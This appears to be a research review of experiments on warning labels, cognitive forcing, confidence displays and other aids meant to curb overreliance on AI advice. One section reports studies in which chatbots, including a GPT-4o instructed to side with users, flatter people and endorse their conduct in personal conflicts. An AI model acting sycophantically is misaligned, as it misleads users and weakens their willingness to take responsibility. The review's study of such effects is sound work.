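Each risk card described a problem, showed a chatbot giving a bad answer to a health question, and explained what was wrong with the answer. The additional cards covered causes of such problems, for example that chatbots generate text from probabilities and that their claims are hard to trace to a source. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card and rate how important it was before moving on.

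All five groups then read the same five conversations, in which ChatGPT answered questions about diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information on 11 items, such as whether they would act on its advice.

Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had read cards. This is a moderate effect (*Cohen's d* = −0.45, the difference between the averages in standard deviations). Cards about health reduced trust more than general ones (d = −0.26), even though the general cards also used health conversations as examples. Explaining how the risks arise may have had a small additional effect (d = −0.21), but it was not statistically significant.

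Zhou and colleagues had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to use AI, but confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 among people who had read cards and 3.97 in the baseline group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In written comments, many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

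Higher confidence would not necessarily have been an improvement. In the baseline group, people who knew least about AI were the most confident about when to rely on it, and they also trusted it most. The cards reduced trust more among these people, bringing them closer to participants who knew more. Only people who already knew a lot about AI became more confident after reading the cards. Less knowledgeable users who became less sure of their judgement may have been right to do so.

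The findings about knowledge are tentative. Zhou and colleagues measured knowledge with only two questions, and they were exploring the data, not testing a prediction. They also found that people who dislike demanding thought became less confident after reading the cards. Only three of the ten tests gave significant results, so it would be worth repeating the study to check them.

The cards affected some uses of AI more than others. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and an ordinary web search for five kinds of health need. Reading the cards shifted their preferences away from chatbots for medical questions and for help in living with a condition or impairment. It made no significant difference to the other three, and all groups still preferred chatbots for companionship. An invented fact probably matters less to a lonely person who wants to talk than to a person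 choosing a medicine.

### "I do have concern for others"

Some participants accepted everything on the cards but did not think it applied to them. One wrote that being aware of the risks meant that none of them was much of a personal concern, and added, "I do have concern for others." Fewer participants recognised that the risks might apply to them. One of these wrote that loss of critical thinking "happens with me too."

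Others expected to encounter fewer errors than the cards suggested. One participant said the AI in the examples gave much worse answers than any they had used. Another thought the difference might come from paying $20 a month for ChatGPT, and blamed some of the bad answers on users who had not given the chatbot enough information. The Shanghai students similarly blamed their own prompts for a chatbot's mistakes.

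These beliefs may be correct, since paid models often are better and someone who knows about a risk may manage it well. Zhou and colleagues did not test how many errors these participants would have caught, or ask everyone to rate both their own risk and other people's. The comments therefore show that some users think this way, but not how common such beliefs are or whether they are wrong.

The examples may have taught a few people that they can miss a chatbot's errors. One participant admitted thinking that some of the responses were fine until reading what was wrong with them. A general notice can't teach this in the same way, because it gives readers no responses to misjudge.

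Zhou and colleagues also did not measure reliance. Participants never had to accept, reject or check an answer, so we don't know whether the cards would change what people do. Every group saw a warning, so the results show how the cards compared with the standard notice but not whether the notice itself has any effect. Without a measure of how accurate AI is on such questions, we can't tell whether a trust rating of 2.73 or 3.13 better matches AI's actual accuracy.

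### Warnings about flattery

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users and flatter them even when the users are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict and repair it.

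Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether labels could undo this. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that they had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. Participants sent eight messages. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

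- **Basic label:** the chatbot is AI and not human.
- **Sycophancy label:** the chatbot is AI and may agree with users "even when you are wrong."
- **Impact label:** the same warning, plus a statement that such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the other two labels compared with no label, in Cohen's d. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

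| What participants rated | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's moral qualities | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| How likely they were to use it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

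Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. They cite similar research by Marvel and Ju (2026), *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots caused in political discussions.

The contrast in the table is less sharp than this conclusion suggests. The impact label lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, but only the effect on trust was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, and their results for belief in being right are compatible with a fall of up to 0.20. The labels may therefore have weakened the effect of the flattery slightly,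 but clearly not by much, and their effects on trust were also small.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several explanations, including third-person perception. This fits the comments in Zhou and colleagues' study, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test it. That would have required asking participants how much they thought the chatbot could influence them and other people, then checking whether the label worked better on those who considered themselves vulnerable.

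Another explanation is that flattery works through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Participants who saw the labels felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label might give people a false sense of understanding the system, which might make them rely on it more.

A simpler possibility is that the warning did not help people who were sure they were right. If a woman thinks she was right to leave a friend off a guest list, a chatbot that agrees with her will seem correct. She would have to suspect she was wrong before the warning applied to her. People may also fail to recognise flattery as it happens. Bo and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 24 people in their experiment did not notice that a chatbot was excessively sycophantic.

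### Warnings that reduced the uptake of errors

Experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain had a more encouraging result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to imagine they were doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Participants practised until they could apply the rule.

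Participants then classified 60 samples with an AI system's recommendation above each picture. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the other 10, all of which had the same 40/60 or 60/40 mix of colours. Finally, they classified 25 samples without the AI, which tested whether they would repeat its mistake.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither statement. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI can help reduce human error. Half of them then read that AI systems can be biased and wrong.

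| Message | Errors on samples where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar samples later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| First experiment: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second experiment: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Second experiment: general warning | 17% | 14% |

The general warning reduced errors by nearly half, both while people used the AI and afterwards. People who saw a warning did not make noticeably more mistakes in either experiment on the samples where the AI was right. The warnings therefore made people's reliance on the AI better calibrated.

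Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error instead of the rate of success, but their evidence for this wording is weak. In their first experiment, the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the samples with AI. They also cite research by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations after seeing its performance, whether it was shown as an error rate or an accuracy rate.

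The warnings seem to have changed how people treated the AI's advice more than what they believed about its accuracy. At the end of the first experiment, the group that had seen no figure gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate, averaging 22% against a true rate of 17%, yet this group had followed the AI's wrong advice most often. In the second experiment, warned participants estimated the rate at 24% and the others at 21%, a difference that was not significant. However, 93% of the warned group said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. Participants gave their estimates after the task, so the estimates reflect what they had seen as well as what they had read.

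In a third experiment, with 243 people, the warning gave only partial protection. People who read it and then worked with the AI still made more errors than people who read it and worked without AI. It might therefore have been better not to give them AI for this task, which people could do nearly perfectly on their own.

### A four-minute lesson

A school lesson can cover more than a warning can, but it won't necessarily improve students' decisions. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 19 Estonian students in their last year of school a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real errors. The text took 4.3 minutes on average. Another 17 students read only a shorter, general introduction.

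The students then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four right and four wrong. They could accept each solution or reject it and choose another answer.

| | General introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions (overreliance) | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected right solutions (underreliance) | 19% | 37% |

The fall in overreliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in underreliance was. Students accepted right solutions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones without the full lesson, but only 14 points more often with it. If anything, students who took the full lesson had become more suspicious and worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, like User B in the first section.

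Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students generally averse to ChatGPT, because students would then have accepted fewer wrong solutions too. Students did accept fewer, but a study of 36 students is too small to show whether the fall was real. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. That range includes the improvement in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, so the two studies do not really contradict each other about overreliance.

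The students who read the full lesson said it taught them more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations, which they may have already known. Feeling better informed could even be a disadvantage, since people who think they understand AI well tend to overestimate their own performance with it.

Puppart and Aru cite several earlier trials with better results. In Morrill and Noetel's trial, a five-minute text about AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In Chiang and Yin's, overreliance fell after people read that a model performed worse on unfamiliar data. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that, in a study of 116 people, a two-hour workshop helped students judge AI answers better. Two hours leaves time to practise, which may matter more than the information.

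### Why some warnings work and others don't

The trials differ in what people had to do, what they read and when they read it:

| Trial | Message | When people saw it | How they could check an answer | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | A sentence about AI errors | Once, just before the task | Compare two colours | Accepted fewer wrong answers |
| Puppart and Aru | A four-minute text | Once, just before the task | Solve a hard puzzle | Rejected more right answers |
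| Ibrahim and colleagues | One to three sentences | Throughout the conversation | Judge their own behaviour fairly | No reliable change |
| Zhou and colleagues | A series of cards | Once, just before reading the chats | Consult another source | Not measured |

The wording probably isn't the main reason for the different results. Vicente and Matute's general warning worked, although it contained little more than the standard chatbot notice. The Estonian text was far more detailed and included examples, but didn't produce a clear improvement. Timing doesn't explain much either. Most of the warnings came immediately before the task, and the one that stayed on the screen throughout had little effect.

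The difficulty of checking is a better explanation. A warning may persuade people to check more answers, but it doesn't make them better at spotting errors. Suppose a warning raises the share of answers they check from half to three quarters. If a check catches 95% of errors, the share of errors they miss falls from 53% to 29%. If a check catches only 20%, it falls from 90% to 85%.

The Deusto task was close to the first of these cases, because anyone who looked at the sample could see which colour was more common. The Estonian puzzles were much harder. The students rejected ChatGPT's wrong solutions 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four remaining options. Many seem to have doubted the solution without being able to work out a better one, which would help explain why they doubted right solutions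 too.

A chatbot's verdict on a personal conflict is even harder to check, because it flatters the person checking it. Most health questions are also more like the puzzles than the tissue samples, because a patient can't tell from an answer whether the dose in it is correct, though she can look it up if she knows where.

This explanation comes from comparing studies that also differ in many other ways, including their participants and the share of wrong answers. The AI was wrong on one in six samples in the Deusto experiments and on half of the puzzles in Estonia. Nobody has yet given the same warning to people working on easy and hard versions of the same task. The explanation also can't account for every result, since most trainees in the spacecraft simulation who received only a warning still overlooked the first fault that their aid missed.

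These trials also do not show how long a warning's effect lasts. In the Deusto experiments, the warning was still affecting decisions at the end of a session of about 14 minutes. A chatbot user may see the same notice thousands of times, usually below an answer that turns out to be fine, and could learn to ignore it.

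## Trials of help given at the moment of decision

Some interventions deal with the particular answer a user is reading, unlike a general notice that AI can make mistakes, which doesn't show which answers are wrong. They make her think before she accepts the answer, show her how likely it is to be wrong, or make it easier to check. They can work even if her opinion of AI and of herself stays the same.

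### When a check is worth the time

Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds the error if there is one, while an error that gets past the user costs her an hour. If the chance that an answer is wrong is *p*, a check saves 60*p* minutes on average. It is worth doing when

**60*p* > 2, or *p* > 3.3%**

If 2% of answers are wrong, checking 100 of them takes 200 minutes and saves 120, so the user is better off checking none. She will then accept every wrong answer she doesn't happen to notice, and a researcher who looked only at how many wrong answers she accepted could record an overreliance rate close to 100%. But her choice is sensible, and she may know exactly how often she will be wrong. To show that she is too optimistic, the researcher would need other evidence, such as her estimating the error rate at 2% when it is 10%.

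The threshold also depends on how many errors the check finds and how long it takes. If the check finds only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 6.7%. If a link to the right page cuts the check to 20 seconds and the check still finds every error, the threshold falls to about 0.6%.

Users can gain even more from knowing which answers to check. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong, and a display marks 20 as doubtful, including 4 of the wrong ones.

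| What the user checks | Minutes spent | Minutes saved | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 answers | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| 20 answers at random | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| The 20 marked answers | 40 | 240 | 200 |

The user does best by leaving 80 answers unchecked, even though one of them is wrong. This works only because the marks are mostly in the right places. If the display marked answers at random, she would gain a tenth as much for the same effort.

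### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people so that they think before settling on an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. From photographs of meals, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate out of about ten options, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals.

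In two versions of the task, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately, in one case with a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The other three versions put something in the way:

- **Answer first.** People made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- **Wait.** People saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- **Ask for it.** The advice appeared only if people clicked a button.

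All three give people a chance to form their own answer before they see the AI's. If the two answers differ, they have a reason to read the explanation closely. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three versions as one group, and found no significant differences among them. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
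| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people were no more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

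The more people liked and trusted a version, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore end up with one that protects users poorly from the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from the forcing designs on the task as a whole. But when the AI was wrong, they and the other participants improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove.

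Later trials have given mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies in which people had to find the shortest path through a network or correct mistakes in a text. Giving them only part of the explanation for the AI's suggestion, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced overreliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. People who pause can recheck a path through a network, but pausing doesn't help much if they have no way to tell who will become violent.

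Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, used questions instead of delays. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

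People who thought about assumptions accepted the faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed statistically significantly, but neither differed reliably from the group that answered no questions, so the experiment doesn't show that thinking about assumptions is better than answering no questions. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no questions. But the model also reversed the effect of the planted errors, so Ghosh and colleagues may have accidentally set it up to predict inaccurate feedback rather than accurate feedback.

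A delay can also appear only when a user seems too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced pause at moments of high trust reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not stop people from rejecting good advice, possibly because it gave them no new reason to believe it.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer helps most when people know which of their own answers to doubt. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer. Participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when least confident in their own and 36% of the time when most confident. Relying on confidence in this way is a good policy only if confident answers are more often right. In Fernandes and colleagues' study of logic problems,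 people's confidence only weakly predicted whether their answers were correct.

### Showing how likely an answer is to be wrong

A confidence display lets people compare the AI's chance of being right with their own. Suppose a user is 75% sure of her answer, and an AI that disagrees shows 80% confidence. She should switch if the display is accurate. But if the AI is right only 70% of the time when it shows 80% confidence, she should keep her answer, and the display would mislead her into switching.

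Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 252 people guess whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's choice and confidence, and then made a final decision. The AI's accuracy was 70% for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

Half of the participants got no help in judging the display. The other half read that the AI was underconfident, overconfident or well calibrated, and saw the right answers during ten practice photographs. All participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback. In the table, "misuse" is the researchers' score for relying on wrong advice and "disuse" is their score for rejecting right advice. The scores are useful mainly for comparing groups.

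| AI's confidence | Help given | Noticed that confidence was too high or too low | Misuse | Disuse | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| Too high | None | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Too high | Explanation and feedback | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| Too low | None | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| Too low | Explanation and feedback | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |

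Without help, only about a quarter of the people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence, and as a group they gained less from its advice than people whose AI had accurate confidence. Those who missed it weren't necessarily careless, because nobody told them which answers were right, and over ten photographs, an AI with 80% confidence and 70% accuracy gives on average only one more wrong answer than its confidence implies.

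With help, most people recognised the overconfidence. Misuse fell, but disuse rose, and accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants had begun to distrust the AI's choices as well as its confidence, although its choices were as good as before. In principle, they could have subtracted ten points from every confidence figure and lost nothing. But the message they read gave the example of an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the actual one. This may have led some to correct too much.

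Many chatbots express doubt in words instead of numbers, and these words are often a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think", so a user who checked only hedged answers would miss them. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40%. As a predictor of error, hedging had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

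Better hedges could make a large difference. Steyvers and colleagues predicted this from answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the prediction by adding hedges to all of an AI's incorrect turns and none of its correct ones. Acceptance of incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns went from 79% to 74%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The gap in acceptance between correct and incorrect turns therefore grew from 20 to 40 percentage points.

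The researchers could place these hedges perfectly because they knew the answers. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, 29 hedges fell on incorrect turns and 13 on correct ones. The misplaced hedges made people less likely to think those turns were correct. An imperfect display can therefore cause overreliance when it fails to mark an error and underreliance when it marks a good answer.

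Some displays highlight the doubtful parts of an answer, but more detailed highlighting doesn't always help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations in the text didn't increase agreement, but people opened fewer links and searched the web less. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. A display like this could leave users worse off if it leaves many errors unmarked, since they would also stop looking for errors themselves.

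An AI system can also withhold advice when it is unsure. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people an AI adviser on personal finance that either always made a recommendation or sometimes made none. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more advice from the adviser that sometimes made none, apparently because weighing a recommendation for every decision tired them. People who thought they knew little tended to accept less. All of the advice was sound and the AI withheld it at random, so the experiment could measure underreliance but not whether withholding advice would protect people from wrong answers.

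### Three aids compared on the same questions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared several ways of presenting a language model's advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for each question and chose which to show at random.

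One group saw the ordinary advice. The others saw one of three altered versions:

- **Disclaimer:** a sentence at the end reminded people to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** red and pink marks showed words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to work it out.

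The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means the participant moved more than halfway towards the AI's estimate, and advice is rated better or worse relative to the participant's first estimate.

| Version | LSAT: followed right advice | LSAT: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed better advice | Jars: followed worse advice |
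|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and the implicit answer clearly reduced overreliance. People also followed correct advice less often, though that drop was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. In the jar task, people who had to finish the calculation themselves followed good and bad advice equally often. They relied less on the AI but were no better at telling when to follow its advice.

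Bo and colleagues measured how well people told right advice from wrong by dividing the rate at which they followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that they couldn't tell the difference. Only the disclaimer produced a significant improvement, from 1.17 to 1.62, and only on the logic questions. The researchers compared this ratio 12 times, so one positive result could easily be luck. Still, the disclaimer was a single sentence and did at least as well as the more elaborate aids. It also took people less time, whereas the implicit answer took much longer.

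Answering first is not enough to keep people from following wrong advice. The group with ordinary advice followed wrong advice on more than half of the logic questions, even though they had already given a different answer. On these questions, people's confidence also rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one, so they would not have been able to tell from how certain they felt which decisions to reconsider.

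Low stakes may explain some of this overreliance. Participants could earn at most 26 cents in bonuses for four questions, each of which they answered twice. If the researchers divided the bonus evenly, each right answer was worth about three cents. The basic pay was about 13 cents a minute, so a participant who valued her time at that rate would spend at most 15 extra seconds on an answer, even if she were sure of correcting a mistake. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people overrely on AI less often when checking is more worthwhile, so the same crowdworkers might be more careful if a mistake could waste an hour of their time.

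A review of the wider literature also found no aid that works reliably. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) examined 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. They counted seven positive influences on reliance, five negative and six with no clear effect. They listed cognitive forcing as helpful and displays of AI uncertainty as having no effect.

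These counts are only a rough guide. Raees and Papangelis did not combine the studies' results into an overall estimate, and they cite only one study for their conclusion about uncertainty displays. Some of the negative influences, such as difficult tasks, are not aids. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, so the results may not hold for professionals at work.

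### Telling people how good they are

Feedback, unlike the other aids, is meant to change what people believe about themselves. If users overrate their ability to catch AI errors, showing them their results might make them more careful. But the tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* showed that people who learn they are better than they thought can end up relying on AI less appropriately.

The tutorial showed people the right answers to logic problems and explained why their own wrong choices were wrong. It worked better for those who had overrated themselves. At first they relied on the AI too little, perhaps because they thought they were better at the problems than it was. After the tutorial, they were more modest and relied on the AI more appropriately. Across all participants, however, the improvement in reliance was small enough to be due to chance.

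A true belief can make results worse. Suppose an AI gets 70% of problems right, and a user gets 60% right but thinks she gets only 40%. She lets the AI decide everything and scores 70%. Then she learns her true score, feels more confident, and uses her own answer for half of the problems, chosen at random. Her score falls to 65% because she knows her overall accuracy but not which problems she is good at. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may similarly have given people an illusion of superiority over the AI.

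*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a more encouraging study by Ma and colleagues, in which people whose confidence better matched their accuracy relied on AI more rationally. The two results could both hold if knowing your average score affects reliance differently from knowing which of your answers to doubt. A user can learn her average from a single number, but she needs practice or a good sense of the subject to judge each of her answers.

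The tutorial also dealt with people's skill at solving problems, not at catching errors. To change what people believe about how well they catch errors, researchers would have to tell them what share of the AI's wrong answers they had accepted. They would then have to see whether people checked later answers more carefully.

### Making checks cheaper

If people skip checks because checking takes too long, making it quicker should help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without AI. For example, a person can quickly check a route drawn through a maze by looking for places where the line crosses a wall, but checking a written explanation of why the route is correct might take longer than solving the maze.

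Links to sources can also make checking easier, because they give the user something outside the answer to compare it with. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which both clickable sources and explanations influenced people's trust in AI. But when an answer is wrong, the explanation usually comes from the same model that made the mistake. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that explanations can make people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong.

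In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors often use. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan and may notice where the reasoning goes wrong. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked such expertise, which may be why longer explanations did not help them.

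Giving people more than one answer to choose from does not necessarily make them check the answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. This helped them greatly on the 46 questions the model had got right, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it had got wrong. The researchers did not find this imbalance when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, and so had no wrong answer from the model to copy.

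Prompts can also direct users' attention to a possible flaw. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. A user can read a question such as "Does this source cover your country?" in a few seconds and know what to look for. But somebody has to know which question to ask, and a question about the wrong part of the answer would waste the user's time.

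Most of this evidence comes from tasks with one right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* points out that earlier studies of overreliance mainly used multiple-choice decisions, while people often use chatbots to write and summarise. Links beside sentences in a summary can help a reader spot a false sentence, but they don't mark facts that the chatbot left out. To find an omission, the reader may have to read the whole source, which can take as long as writing the summary herself.
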